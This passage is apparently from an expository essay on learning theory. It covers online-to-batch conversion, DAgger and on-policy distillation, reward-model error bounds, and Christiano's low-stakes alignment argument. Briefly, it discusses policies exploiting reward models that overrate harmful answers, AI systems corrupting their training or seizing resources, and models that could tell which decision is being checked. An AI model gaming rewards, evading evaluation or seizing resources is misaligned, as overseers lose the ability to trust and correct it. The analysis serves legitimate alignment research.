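where $R_T$ stands for the regret bound. The last term allows for two kinds of luck: the iterates may have met unusually easy examples, or the comparator unusually hard ones. At 95% confidence and 10,000 examples it comes to about 0.054, so the whole bound is about 0.066. Most of that is ordinary sampling error. A developer who skipped online learning and simply chose the expert with the lowest loss on the same 10,000 examples would get about 0.072 from a similar argument.

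Almost any optimal guarantee for ordinary optimisation can be recovered from an online algorithm. Orabona uses results like these to argue against the belief that online algorithms must do worse on i.i.d. data because they are designed for adversaries.

A developer can also freeze a starting point for another learner. In *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning*, Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar (2019) treat each round as a whole task. Their algorithm learns initial parameters, which a second online learner then adapts to each task. If the best parameters for the different tasks all lie in a region a tenth as wide as the full parameter space, the bound on average regret per task eventually shrinks to about a tenth of its size, up to constant factors. They also prove a conversion showing that the learned starting point has low expected loss on new tasks from the same distribution.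 Their theory requires convex losses, and the learner still has to update within each task.

### How the assumptions fare for large networks

The proof assumes that each example is new to the model, and pretraining meets this assumption well. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) describes language-model pretraining as typically a single pass over a large corpus. Each batch then consists of unseen text, so the training loss estimates the same quantity as the loss on held-out data. Later passes over the same examples would no longer test the model on anything new. Orabona warns that resampling from a training set minimises the loss on that set, which is a different problem from minimising the expected loss on new data.

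The assumption of i.i.d. data is less accurate. Words in a document depend heavily on one another, so it is more natural to count each document as one example, which reduces the number of examples by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Shuffling the documents helps, but developers often change the mix of sources during a run. In reinforcement learning, the model also produces much of its own training data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) adapts the conversion to outcomes that depend on the model's predictions by drawing each outcome from the distribution that the current predictor induces.

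A network's loss isn't convex in its weights, so the theorem does not justify averaging the iterates. It would still cover a randomly chosen iterate, but developers don't choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) at random. They usually deploy one from near the end of training, and a bound on the average only weakly limits the excess loss of any particular version. With a total regret of 118, the last 118 versions could in principle each have an excess loss of 1 if the rest had none. The same difficulty appears in *Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning*, which shows that a language model's average online regret equals the average excess loss of the models one would get by stopping training after one example, after two, and so on. The paper's bound therefore applies to that average, and it is larger by a logarithmic factor than the rate expected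 for a single stopping time. For convex problems, Orabona describes a 2019 method by Ashok Cutkosky that changes an online learner slightly so that the guarantee applies to its last iterate.

The larger difficulty is that nobody has proved a low regret bound for training a large network, where regret is measured against the best possible setting of its weights. Lugosi and Neu (2023), in *Online-to-PAC Conversions*, call it hopeless to get meaningful bounds on excess loss for such large classes of functions if the bounds have to hold for every data distribution.

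However, the step of the proof showing that each new example is a fair test does not use regret. For any network trained in one pass on i.i.d. examples, the average training loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average expected loss of its successive versions. With losses between 0 and 1 and 10,000 examples, the probability that the true average exceeds the observed one by more than about 0.024 is at most 5%. The restriction on losses matters because the usual pretraining loss has no upper limit.

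A developer can estimate the final checkpoint's loss by testing it on fresh data. With 10,000 examples and losses between 0 and 1, the measured average is within about 0.014 of the true average with 95% probability. The conversion adds a comparison with the best alternative in the class, and that comparison requires a regret bound.

### When the deployment distribution differs

All of these results are about new examples from the training distribution. Let $P$ be that distribution and $Q$ the one the model meets in use. Their total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any event. If losses lie between 0 and 1, changing the distribution changes the expected loss of any fixed model by at most $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. The frozen model's loss may rise by that much while the comparator's falls by as much, so

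$$F_Q(x) - F_Q(u) \le F_P(x) - F_P(u) + 2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

A distance of 0.05 can therefore increase the excess loss by as much as 0.10. This raises the bound for Hedge from 0.012 to 0.112, most of which comes from the shift.

This worst case is possible. Suppose models A and B make equally many errors per 10,000 training inputs. On 9,500 of those inputs, A makes 500 more errors than B. On the other 500, A is always right and B is always wrong. In deployment, a new kind of input replaces those 500, and A is always wrong on it while B is always right. A now makes 1,000 more errors than B per 10,000 inputs, although 95% of the inputs are of the same kind as before.

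More training data does not help, because it reduces only the 0.012. But total variation can greatly exaggerate the danger. If every deployment prompt contains a date later than any in the training data, the distance is 1 and the bound is useless, even if the model handles the new dates well. A tighter guarantee would have to account for which changes affect the model's loss.

### Online learners that nobody runs

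Online-to-batch conversion requires a developer to run a low-regret algorithm, and such algorithms can be very slow. For logistic regression, one of the simplest methods for sorting inputs into two classes, *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) reduced the number of steps needed for near-optimal regret from about $B^{18}n^{37}$ to $B^3n^5$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $B$ limits the size of the comparator's weights. Even so, with 1,000 examples, the $n^5$ factor alone is $10^{15}$.

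Lugosi and Neu found a way to use a regret bound without running the online learner. Their online-to-PAC conversion applies to an ordinary training algorithm that takes $n$ i.i.d. examples and outputs a model $W$. It bounds the generalisation error, which is the model's expected loss on a new example minus its average loss on the training examples. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard framework for guarantees about learning from i.i.d. data.)

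The proof imagines an online learner playing a "generalisation game" on the same examples. In round $t$:

1. The online learner chooses a probability distribution $P_t$ over models.
2. Each model $w$ receives the cost $c_t(w) = \ell(w,Z_t) - F(w)$, its loss on training example $Z_t$ minus its expected loss.
3. The online learner pays the average cost under $P_t$ and then sees $Z_t$.

The online learner's expected total cost in this game is zero whatever it does, because it chooses before it sees $Z_t$, and every model's loss on a fresh example equals its expected loss on average.

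The trained model $W$ is different because the training algorithm has already seen all the examples. If it overfits, it has unusually low losses on them, and its total cost in the game is negative. By definition, this total is exactly $-n$ times the generalisation error. Subtracting it from the online learner's total cost gives the regret against $W$, so

$$\text{generalisation error} = \frac{\text{regret against } W}{n} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\langle P_t,c_t\rangle,$$

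where $\langle P_t,c_t\rangle$ is the online learner's cost in round $t$. The last term averages to zero. If some online learner has a regret of at most $R$ against every possible comparator, the expected generalisation error is at most $R/n$.

Suppose that a developer uses 10,000 examples to choose one of 16 candidate networks, by any procedure. The costs in the game lie between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide as before, so Hedge's regret bound is about 236 instead of 118. The expected generalisation error of the chosen network is then at most about 0.024. No procedure could typically choose a network with a training error of 2% and a true error of 10%, because its total cost in the game would be −800 and Hedge's regret against it would be about 800, well above the bound of 236. The developer never has to run Hedge because, as Lugosi and Neu stress, it is enough that the online learner exists.

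Networks with adjustable weights form an infinite class, so the logarithm of the number of candidates needs a replacement. Fix a prior distribution over weights before looking at the data, and let $D$ be the relative entropy between the distribution of weights that training produces and this prior. $D$ is larger the more the training data has changed the distribution. For losses between 0 and 1, one of Lugosi and Neu's bounds is

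$$\sqrt{\frac{3D+9}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all training algorithms at once. With a million examples and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.056 if $D$ is 1,000 but about 0.55 if $D$ is 100,000. A large network can thus have a useful guarantee, provided training moves it only a modest distance from the prior. The number of weights does not appear in the formula.

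For a model with one exact setting of its weights and a continuous prior, $D$ is infinite. A developer can make $D$ finite by adding some randomness to the weights. Alternatively, the developer can use bounds that Lugosi and Neu derive from a different measure of distance, which can stay finite for a single setting.

A small generalisation error is also a weaker result than a small excess loss. A model that is wrong on 40% of the training examples and 40% of new ones has a generalisation error of zero. But the developer can measure the training loss and add the bound on generalisation error to get an upper limit on the expected loss on new examples. Large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so a small bound can be enough to show that this expected loss is low.

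### Dependent data and language models

Independence turns out to be easier to relax than one might expect. Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions*, consider data such as stock prices or daily energy use, where each observation depends on recent ones but the dependence fades. They make the imaginary online learner wait, so that in round $t$ it knows only the examples up to $t-d$. The expected generalisation error is then at most

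$$\frac{\text{regret with delay } d}{n} + \phi_d,$$

where $\phi_d$ limits how much the examples up to $t-d$ can still reveal about the loss at time $t$. A longer delay reduces $\phi_d$ but increases the regret.

One way to handle a delay of 25 is to run 25 copies of Hedge in rotation, so that each sees every 25th example. With the 16 networks and 10,000 examples, each copy plays 400 rounds and has a regret of at most about 47. The total regret is at most about 1,180, or 0.118 per example, which is five times the bound without a delay. The 10,000 dependent examples are worth about as much as 400 independent ones. *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies* (2024) extends the approach to dependence that follows a graph instead of a timeline. The method of Abélès and colleagues still requires the process to be stationary, meaning that its distribution does not change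 over time, so it doesn't help with the shift from $P$ to $Q$.

Several papers have proved bounds specifically for language models, some without using regret. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) bounds the gap between a model's pretraining loss and its expected loss by a constant times $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/N}$, where $N$ is the number of training tokens. The constant is larger when tokens depend more strongly on each other. With a trillion tokens, even a constant of 10,000 would give a gap of at most about 0.02 at 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$). However, the formula has no term for the range of networks that training could have produced, which a bound for a network fitted to those same tokens would normally need.

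*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) also treats tokens as they occur in real documents, without assuming that they are independent. Its bounds apply to next tokens drawn afresh for the contexts in the training data. They do not cover new contexts, which make up most of what users type. The paper argues that the bounds still predict generalisation, because many contexts, such as the start of a sentence, allow a wide range of next tokens.

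*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) uses online-to-batch conversion directly. It starts with an online learner that sees questions with correct answers, and derives a high-probability guarantee for the quality of a fixed policy's answers to new questions. This is close to how developers fine-tune language models on example answers. But the new questions have to come from the same distribution as the training questions. The analysis also covers only the paper's own learning algorithm, although the authors believe it extends to other algorithms with suitable regret bounds.

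### Learnable from samples but not against an adversary

The conversion goes in only one direction. Orabona points out that it does not show that every problem learnable from i.i.d. data has an online learner with sublinear regret. The standard counterexample is learning the cutoff $\theta$ of a threshold rule, which labels a number $x$ between 0 and 1 as "high" if $x \ge \theta$ and "low" otherwise.

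This is easy with $n$ i.i.d. examples that are correctly labelled. The learner chooses any cutoff between the largest number labelled "low" and the smallest labelled "high", then freezes it. It can misclassify a new number only if that number falls between those two, which would make it the closest of all $n+1$ numbers to the true cutoff on its side. At most two numbers can be closest on their side, and the new number is equally likely to hold any position among the $n+1$. The probability of an error is therefore at most $2/(n+1)$, or about 0.0002 after 10,000 examples.

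An adversary can make the same problem impossible to learn. It first presents 0.5 and tosses a coin to decide the label. If the label is "high", the cutoff must be at or below 0.5, and the adversary presents 0.25 next. If the label is "low", it presents 0.75. It keeps halving the interval of possible cutoffs, tossing a coin each time. No learner can predict the coin, so every learner makes 5,000 errors in expectation over 10,000 rounds. Some cutoff is always consistent with all the labels, so the best threshold in hindsight makes no errors. Regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

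The adversary needs numbers of unlimited precision for this. If inputs have only 32 binary digits, a learner that always predicts with the majority of the remaining cutoffs makes at most 32 errors, however long the game lasts. The example is still useful because the assumption about the data accounts for the whole difference between the two kinds of guarantee. For thresholds on i.i.d. data, a frozen model has an excellent guarantee, even though no online learner has one that holds for every sequence. Against a frozen model, the adversary could keep presenting numbers between the frozen cutoff and the true one, and the model would get every one of them wrong.

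There is a good deal of room between i.i.d. data and an adversary. Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Simulators*, let the inputs depend on one another in any way, but give the learner a simulator that can generate sample sequences of inputs. The correct labels come from a fixed rule chosen before the inputs are drawn. With an exact simulator, $N$ sample sequences and a rule from the comparator class, they achieve regret of order

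$$d\log_2 T + \frac{dT}{N},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds, $d$ is 1. With 10,000 rounds and 10,000 sample sequences, the regret is around 14, up to a constant factor, compared with 5,000 against the adversary.

If no rule in the class fits the labels, sample sequences are no longer enough for low regret, even for some classes with a VC dimension of 1. A simulator that can continue any given partial sequence, much as a language model continues a text, brings the regret back down to order $\sqrt{dT}$. If the simulator is inaccurate, the regret increases by an amount that depends on the relative entropy between the real and simulated processes. These results do not cover a frozen model, because they assume that the learner keeps receiving correct labels and updating.

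## Fixed policies whose actions change the inputs they receive

Online-to-batch conversion applies to a frozen model whose new inputs come from the training distribution. For a model that acts over many steps, such as a robot or a coding agent, the inputs depend partly on its own earlier actions. Data that someone else gathered therefore comes from a different distribution than the inputs the model will receive, even if the environment has not changed.

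Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a careful human who never drifts towards the edge of the road, so the recordings contain no views from there. The program steers slightly differently, eventually drifts to the edge, and receives views that were not in its training data. Let $d_\pi$ be the distribution of states (situations) that a policy $\pi$ reaches, averaged over the steps of a run. The training data comes from $d_{\pi^*}$, where $\pi^*$ is the expert, but in deployment the states come from $d_\pi$. This is the shift from $P$ to $Q$ again, except that the model's own actions cause it.

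Repeated runs of one frozen policy are still i.i.d. if each run starts afresh under the same rules, so a developer can measure the policy's performance by running it. The developer can't infer that performance from how well the policy predicts the expert's actions on the expert's runs.

### How copying errors compound

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the regret bound for this approach grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose the copy disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states the expert reaches, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake, the copy visits the same states as the expert would, so the probability that it makes any mistake in $T$ steps is at most $\epsilon T$. Mistakes can add at most $T$ to the total cost, so the copy's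 expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $\epsilon T^2$.

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, the probability of a mistake is at most 0.5 and the bound is 25, half the number of steps. How close the copy's loss comes to this bound depends on what happens after a mistake. The table applies to an expert with zero cost.

| After a mistake | Expected number of bad steps out of 50 |
|---|---|
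| The copy is back on course at the next step | 0.5 |
| Every step is bad until a second mistake cancels the first | 9.4 |
| Every later step is bad | 10.9 |
| Every later step is bad, and all mistakes happen at the first step | 25 |

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes the formula for the second row from earlier work on sequence prediction. In the third row, doubling the run to 100 steps raises the number of bad steps from 10.9 to about 37. In the last row, the copy errs at the first step half the time and never errs later in a state the expert would reach, so its error rate over the expert's 50 steps is still 0.01. This case shows that nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions.

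### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which trains the policy on states that it reaches itself.

1. Record the expert's runs and train a first policy to copy them.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train the next policy on all the data collected so far.
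5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for $N$ rounds, then freeze the policy that did best in validation.

In early rounds the expert can also choose some of the actions, because a poor policy acting alone may waste runs on states that later policies never reach.

In terms of online learning, each round of DAgger is one decision. The learner chooses a policy $\pi_i$, and its loss function for that round is

$$\ell_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}[\ell(s,\pi)],$$

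the average disagreement between $\pi$ and the expert in the states that $\pi_i$ reaches. The learner's own choice determines this function, so the sequence of losses isn't i.i.d., and a regret bound that holds for any sequence is exactly what the proof needs. Step 4 follows the leader, since it picks the policy with the best record so far. That rule failed badly in the example with two experts, but it has low regret when the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at no less than some fixed rate. The learner that guessed the average in Orabona's guessing game was also following the leader. Any other learner with sublinear regret would do as well.

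Let $\epsilon_N$ be the average loss of the best single policy over all $N$ rounds, and $\gamma_N$ the learner's average regret. The best of the policies does at least as well as their average, so

$$\min_i \ell_i(\pi_i) \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i) \le \epsilon_N + \gamma_N.$$

The term $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ is the error of policy $i$ in the states that policy $i$ itself reaches, which are the states it will reach after the developer freezes it. At least one policy in the sequence therefore has a low error rate when deployed, and a developer who picks one at random gets the same bound in expectation.

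To turn this error rate into a total cost, Ross and colleagues compare the expert with a policy that controls only the first step before the expert takes over, then with one that controls the first two, and so on. Suppose that one wrong action, followed by the expert for the rest of the run, never adds more than $u$ to the total cost. Each extra step under the policy's control then adds at most $u$ times the probability of a mistake there. If the policy's error rate in its own states is $\epsilon$, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

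$$uT\epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $T = 50$ and $u = 1$, the bound is 0.5 instead of 25. If the expert needs up to five bad steps to recover from a mistake, it is 2.5. But if a mistake can ruin the whole run whatever the expert does afterwards, $u$ is 50 and the bound is 25 again. The guarantee therefore requires that an expert could recover from the policy's mistakes in a few steps, and more training data can't substitute for this.

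The error rate $\epsilon_N$ may also be higher than for plain copying, because one policy has to handle all the states that the successive policies reached, including strange ones that the expert would have avoided. If $\epsilon_N$ is 0.03 instead of 0.01, the bound triples.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A human supplied the correct steering for each image. The policy that learned only from the human's own laps did not improve with more data, because those laps were nearly identical and showed no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger's policy never fell off. The game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, so even the worst mistake was recoverable.

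In a version of Super Mario Bros., a policy trained only to copy the expert left Mario stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get unstuck. A policy trained with DAgger learned to get unstuck. DAgger made less difference in handwriting recognition, where the policy's earlier output is only a small part of each input. It raised accuracy per character from 83.6% to 85.5%.

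Here online theory does give a guarantee for a frozen agent. All the updates happen before deployment, but on states that the policy's own actions lead to. The environment still has to stay the same after the freeze. The developer also needs somewhere to run unfinished policies without serious harm, and an expert who can label whatever states come up.

### When plain copying is enough

The $\epsilon T^2$ bound takes the error rate as given. If one starts instead from the number of recorded runs, plain copying can look much better. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate a result for a developer who fits a model to $n$ complete expert runs by maximising their likelihood, as in next-token prediction. If the class $\Pi$ of candidate models contains the expert, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the copy's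 expected quality, on any scale from 0 to 1 per run, is below the expert's by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With a million candidates and 10,000 runs, this is about 0.058 at 95% confidence, whether a run has 50 steps or 5,000. Longer runs contain more labelled steps, so the error rate per step falls as $T$ grows, which offsets the compounding.

The result fails if no candidate matches the expert exactly, for example when a small model has to copy a large one. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors can then grow with the length of the sequence, even if some model in the class would have done well. They also show that every method that adds up losses step by step, including online methods such as DAgger, has this problem to some degree.

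Noise in the expert's behaviour gives another reason to prefer online imitation. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert that takes a random action with some probability at each step, and a learner that should match the expert without the noise. If the probability is 20%, only about one run in a thousand gets through 31 steps without a random action. The number of recorded runs a learner needs therefore grows exponentially with their length. If the learner produces the runs and only asks the noisy expert for labels, the noise affects the labels but not which states come up, and the required number grows only polynomially. Their on-policy method clearly beat plain copying with noisy teachers on adding 31 numbers modulo 7 and on school mathematics problems.

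### On-policy distillation of language models

A language model's output also changes its input, because each token it writes becomes part of the context for the next. In ordinary distillation, a "student" model learns from answers that a stronger "teacher" wrote, whereas in on-policy distillation the student writes the answers and the teacher scores every token. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, names DAgger as an inspiration. In its method, the penalty for a token is the student's log-probability minus the teacher's, so the student is penalized for tokens that the teacher would have been unlikely to write at that point.

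On-policy distillation is now common. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra this way, using more than ten specialised teachers. Thinking Machines quotes results from Alibaba's Qwen3 models on AIME'24, a mathematics contest. Reinforcement learning raised a student's score from 55.0% to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% using 1,800. But reinforcement learning also trains on the student's own answers, so this comparison mostly shows the value of feedback on every token.

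Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, measured the drift itself. They trained small student models to fix bugs in real software over many turns. The teacher took most turns at first and the student gradually took over, but the teacher labelled every state throughout. The results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of such bugs, were as follows.

| Training method | Student with 4 billion weights | Student with 8 billion weights |
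|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Copying the teacher's runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

With 466 tasks, each score has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so DAgger's lead over on-policy distillation is suggestive but not conclusive. The drift measurements fit the theory well. When the smaller student was trained by plain copying, its divergence from the teacher, measured in the student's own states, first fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training on the teacher's runs continued. With DAgger, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

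These results lack DAgger's guarantee, which would need a regret bound for training large networks. They also depend on whether the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tests this by letting the teacher take over late in the student's runs, in the states where the two disagree most. In every environment, the teacher did better from there than the student had. But *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites findings that teachers are less able to reach a correct answer when they continue a longer piece of the student's text.

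Thinking Machines gives an example in which the teacher doesn't recover from the student's early mistake. A question asked how many ice cubes would be left in a frying pan, and the student treated it as pure arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that started this line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it. After those tokens, even a student that matched the teacher perfectly would have given the wrong answer, so the training has to prevent the early mistake.

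### Reward models that are accurate only on their training data

Developers often have no expert to copy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a policy to score highly on it. The policy's outputs again differ in distribution from the reward model's training data, and this time the optimisation favours outputs that the reward model overrates.

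*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) examines when low test error for the reward model implies low regret for the policy. Regret here is the gap between the policy and the best possible one, divided by the gap between the best and worst policies.

The positive theorem applies to data distributions that give every combination of state and action a nonzero probability. For any such distribution and any regret level $L$ above zero, there is an error threshold below which every reward model leads to a policy with regret under $L$. However, the threshold can be extremely small. Lukas, one of the authors, gives a formula in a summary of the paper in which the threshold is proportional to the probability of the rarest combination. If that probability is one in a million and $L$ is 0.1, the average error may have to be below about 0.00000007, on a scale where the rewards span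 a range of 1.

Logged data is enough under a milder coverage condition, in which neither the trained policy nor the best policy produces any combination of state and action more than $C$ times as often as it appears in the data. An average reward error of $\epsilon$ on the data is then at most $C\epsilon$ on either policy's own behaviour. The trained policy scores at least as well as the best one on the learned reward, so its true reward per step can be lower by at most $2C\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $C = 5$, the loss is at most 0.10. With $C = 100$, the bound rises to 2, which is too loose to be useful. If the data contains only recordings of an expert, no finite $C$ exists for a policy that reaches states the expert never visits.

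The negative theorem starts with a fixed permitted error $\epsilon$. If some policy has regret of at least $L$, and everything it does has a total probability below $\epsilon$ in the data, then some reward model has an error of at most $\epsilon$ but still makes a policy with regret of at least $L$ optimal. The proof constructs this model by keeping the true reward everywhere except on the bad policy's behaviour, which gets a very high reward. Lukas illustrates this with a chatbot that gives harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. If such answers make up 0.1% of the data, a reward model can be completely wrong about them and still have an average error of only 0.001.

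Better data collection may not solve this. If there are 100 harmful styles with no overlap, at least one must make up 1% of the data or less, so no data distribution is safe when a 1% error is permitted. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving far from a reference model, but this doesn't restore the guarantee either if the reference model is sufficiently unlikely to give the bad answers.

These worst-case results show that a bad reward model can still have a low test error, but not that training is likely to produce one. Lukas expects deep learning to do better than the worst case and calls the findings "weak evidence" that current alignment techniques aren't ready for high-stakes use. I think that is about right. Still, the theorem does mean that a low test error alone is a poor argument that a policy optimised against the reward model is safe.

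As with imitation, a developer can collect new labels on the current policy's outputs. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) analyses a loop in which the model generates several answers, annotators or live users choose the best, and the developer refits the reward model and updates the policy. If prompts are i.i.d., the class of reward models contains the true reward, and the best answer always beats the others by a fixed margin, then total regret stays below a constant however long the loop runs. This regret counts only the top-ranked answer and compares it with the best answer the starting model could produce. After enough rounds, the developer could freeze the model and expect very little regret on new prompts from the same distribution.

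Kang's proof also relies on coverage, which it gets because the penalty keeps the probability of every answer within a fixed factor of its probability under the starting model. If the starting model gives a certain harmful answer once in a million samples, the loop will rarely collect a label for it, and the constant in the bound can be very large.

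## Retraining on deployment data when no single decision matters much

Kang's loop collects fresh labels until the model is good enough to freeze. A developer could instead keep such a loop running for as long as the model is in use, and retrain the model on the inputs users send. When those inputs change, the model may do badly until retraining catches up. Christiano's 2021 post *Low-stakes alignment* sets out when this would be good enough.

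### The low-stakes setting

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. A situation is not low-stakes if, for example, an AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from humans.

The definition is meant to isolate one part of the alignment problem. To do what people want, an AI system needs a good training objective and must keep pursuing it on unfamiliar inputs. Christiano argues that in the low-stakes setting, retraining handles the second requirement, so only the problem of finding a good objective remains.

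In the formal version, the system receives inputs $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and produces outputs $y_1,\dots,y_T$.

- $U_t(y)$ is the expected utility if the system outputs $y$ in step $t$ and an aligned model makes every later decision.
- $\rho$ is an upper limit on the difference $U_t(y)-U_t(y')$ between any two outputs, and so on what one bad decision can cost.
- $k$ is the latency. The developer can train the model on all data up to step $t$ before it makes decision $t+k$.

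The target is a total utility within $O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$ of what an aligned model would achieve.

The argument that retraining can meet this target resembles the analysis of DAgger, with $\rho$ in place of $u$, the most that one wrong action could add to the cost if the expert then took over. Let $y^*_t$ be the output an aligned model would choose in step $t$. Because $U_t$ already assumes aligned decisions from then on, $U_{t+1}(y^*_{t+1}) = U_t(y_t)$ in expectation. The intermediate terms therefore cancel, and the total loss of utility is

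$$U_1(y^*_1) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)\big).$$

Suppose an aligned model would achieve a utility of 100 over three decisions. The actual model's first decision lowers the expected total to 98, its second lowers it to 97, and its third is as good as the aligned model's. The loss is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3.

Each term in the sum concerns a single decision and already includes that decision's long-term effects. That makes deployment an ordinary online learning problem, in which stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts the model after each decision to increase an estimate of $U_t$. If the loss is convex and the aligned model stays fixed, SGD has a regret bound that meets the target. Christiano works through the case $k=1$ and says larger values of $k$ are basically the same.

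### What a delay costs

For larger values of $k$, however, the target is much too loose. With a million decisions and a latency of 10,000, the largest possible loss is $1{,}000{,}000\rho$, but $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ is $10{,}000{,}000\rho$. Ignoring constants, a system that made the worst possible decision every time would still meet the target.

A better bound follows from grouping the decisions into blocks.

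1. Divide the $T$ decisions into $T/k$ blocks of $k$ decisions each.
2. Keep the model fixed within each block and retrain it between blocks.
3. Treat each block as one round. Its total loss can vary by up to $k\rho$.
4. Apply an ordinary regret bound, which grows with the range of the losses and the square root of the number of rounds:

$$k\rho\sqrt{T/k} = \rho\sqrt{kT}.$$

The example has 100 blocks, and $\rho\sqrt{kT}$ is $100{,}000\rho$, a tenth of the largest possible loss. With Hedge and 16 alternatives, the exact bound is about $0.12\rho$ per decision. This equals Hedge's bound per round over 100 rounds, because the model has only 100 chances to learn, one per block.

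This assumes the developer can retrain on a whole block before the next one starts. If feedback on every decision takes the full $k$ steps to arrive, the developer can run $k$ copies of the learner in rotation, as with dependent data. Each copy makes $T/k$ decisions, and their combined regret is again about $\rho\sqrt{kT}$.

Christiano's formula would give the right answer if $T$ counted retrainings instead of decisions, since $\rho k\sqrt{100}$ is also $100{,}000\rho$. But in the post, Christiano defines $T$ as the number of inputs. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) repeat the formula in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, with $T$ as the total number of timesteps.

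No algorithm can improve much on $\rho\sqrt{kT}$ in the worst case. Suppose an adversary repeats each loss $k$ times in a row. Feedback on a block then arrives only when the block is over, so the learner faces $T/k$ rounds with stakes of $k\rho$ each. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) proves a lower bound this way.

The result is much older than Christiano's post. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, credit it to Weinberger and Ordentlich, who showed in 2002 that a fixed delay of $\tau$ rounds turns a regret bound $f(n)$ into $(\tau+1)f(n/(\tau+1))$. For a learner whose regret grows with $\sqrt{n}$, this is $\sqrt{(\tau+1)n}$. Joulani and colleagues also point out that delay increases regret much less on i.i.d. data, adding only a term roughly the size of the delay. In the example, that would add on the order of $10{,}000\rho$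 to the regret without delay. Old i.i.d. data is as informative as new data, so the model loses little by learning from it late.

In practice, delays vary. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{d_{\text{tot}}}+\sqrt{T}$ for convex losses, where $d_{\text{tot}}$ is the sum of all the delays. If 99% of the million decisions get feedback at once and the rest wait 10,000 steps, the bound is about $11{,}000\rho$, up to a constant. A few extremely late results needn't matter much either, because the learner can skip them, and each one skipped adds at most $\rho$ to the regret.

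The block argument also implies that a developer can evaluate one random decision per block instead of every decision. The loss on that decision is an unbiased estimate of the block's average loss, and it still varies by at most $\rho$. If the evaluation reveals how each alternative would have done, the same bound holds in expectation with 100 evaluations instead of a million. More evaluations help when the decisions within a block differ, but in the worst case they are all alike and extra evaluations add nothing. Sampling works only if the model can't tell in advance which decision the developer will check.

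### Whether neural networks keep learning

A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the regret bound for SGD does not strictly apply, but Christiano expects a similar bound to hold. If SGD can't find the best possible weights, this limits aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model SGD can learn. Any satisfactory alignment method also requires an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and Christiano thinks this is most of what is needed to justify the bound. The experiments Christiano knew of in 2021 were broadly consistent with such a bound.

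A commenter on the post questioned the comparator. A developer's alternative might be human workers or another kind of system, and these could do better than the best model SGD can learn. Low regret relative to a learnable model would then not guarantee that the AI does as well as the alternative.

The aligned model may also have to change as the system does, but an ordinary regret bound assumes a fixed comparator. Christiano wasn't worried about this, and suggested comparing the system with the best modified version of itself, or with the most capable aligned model at the end of training.

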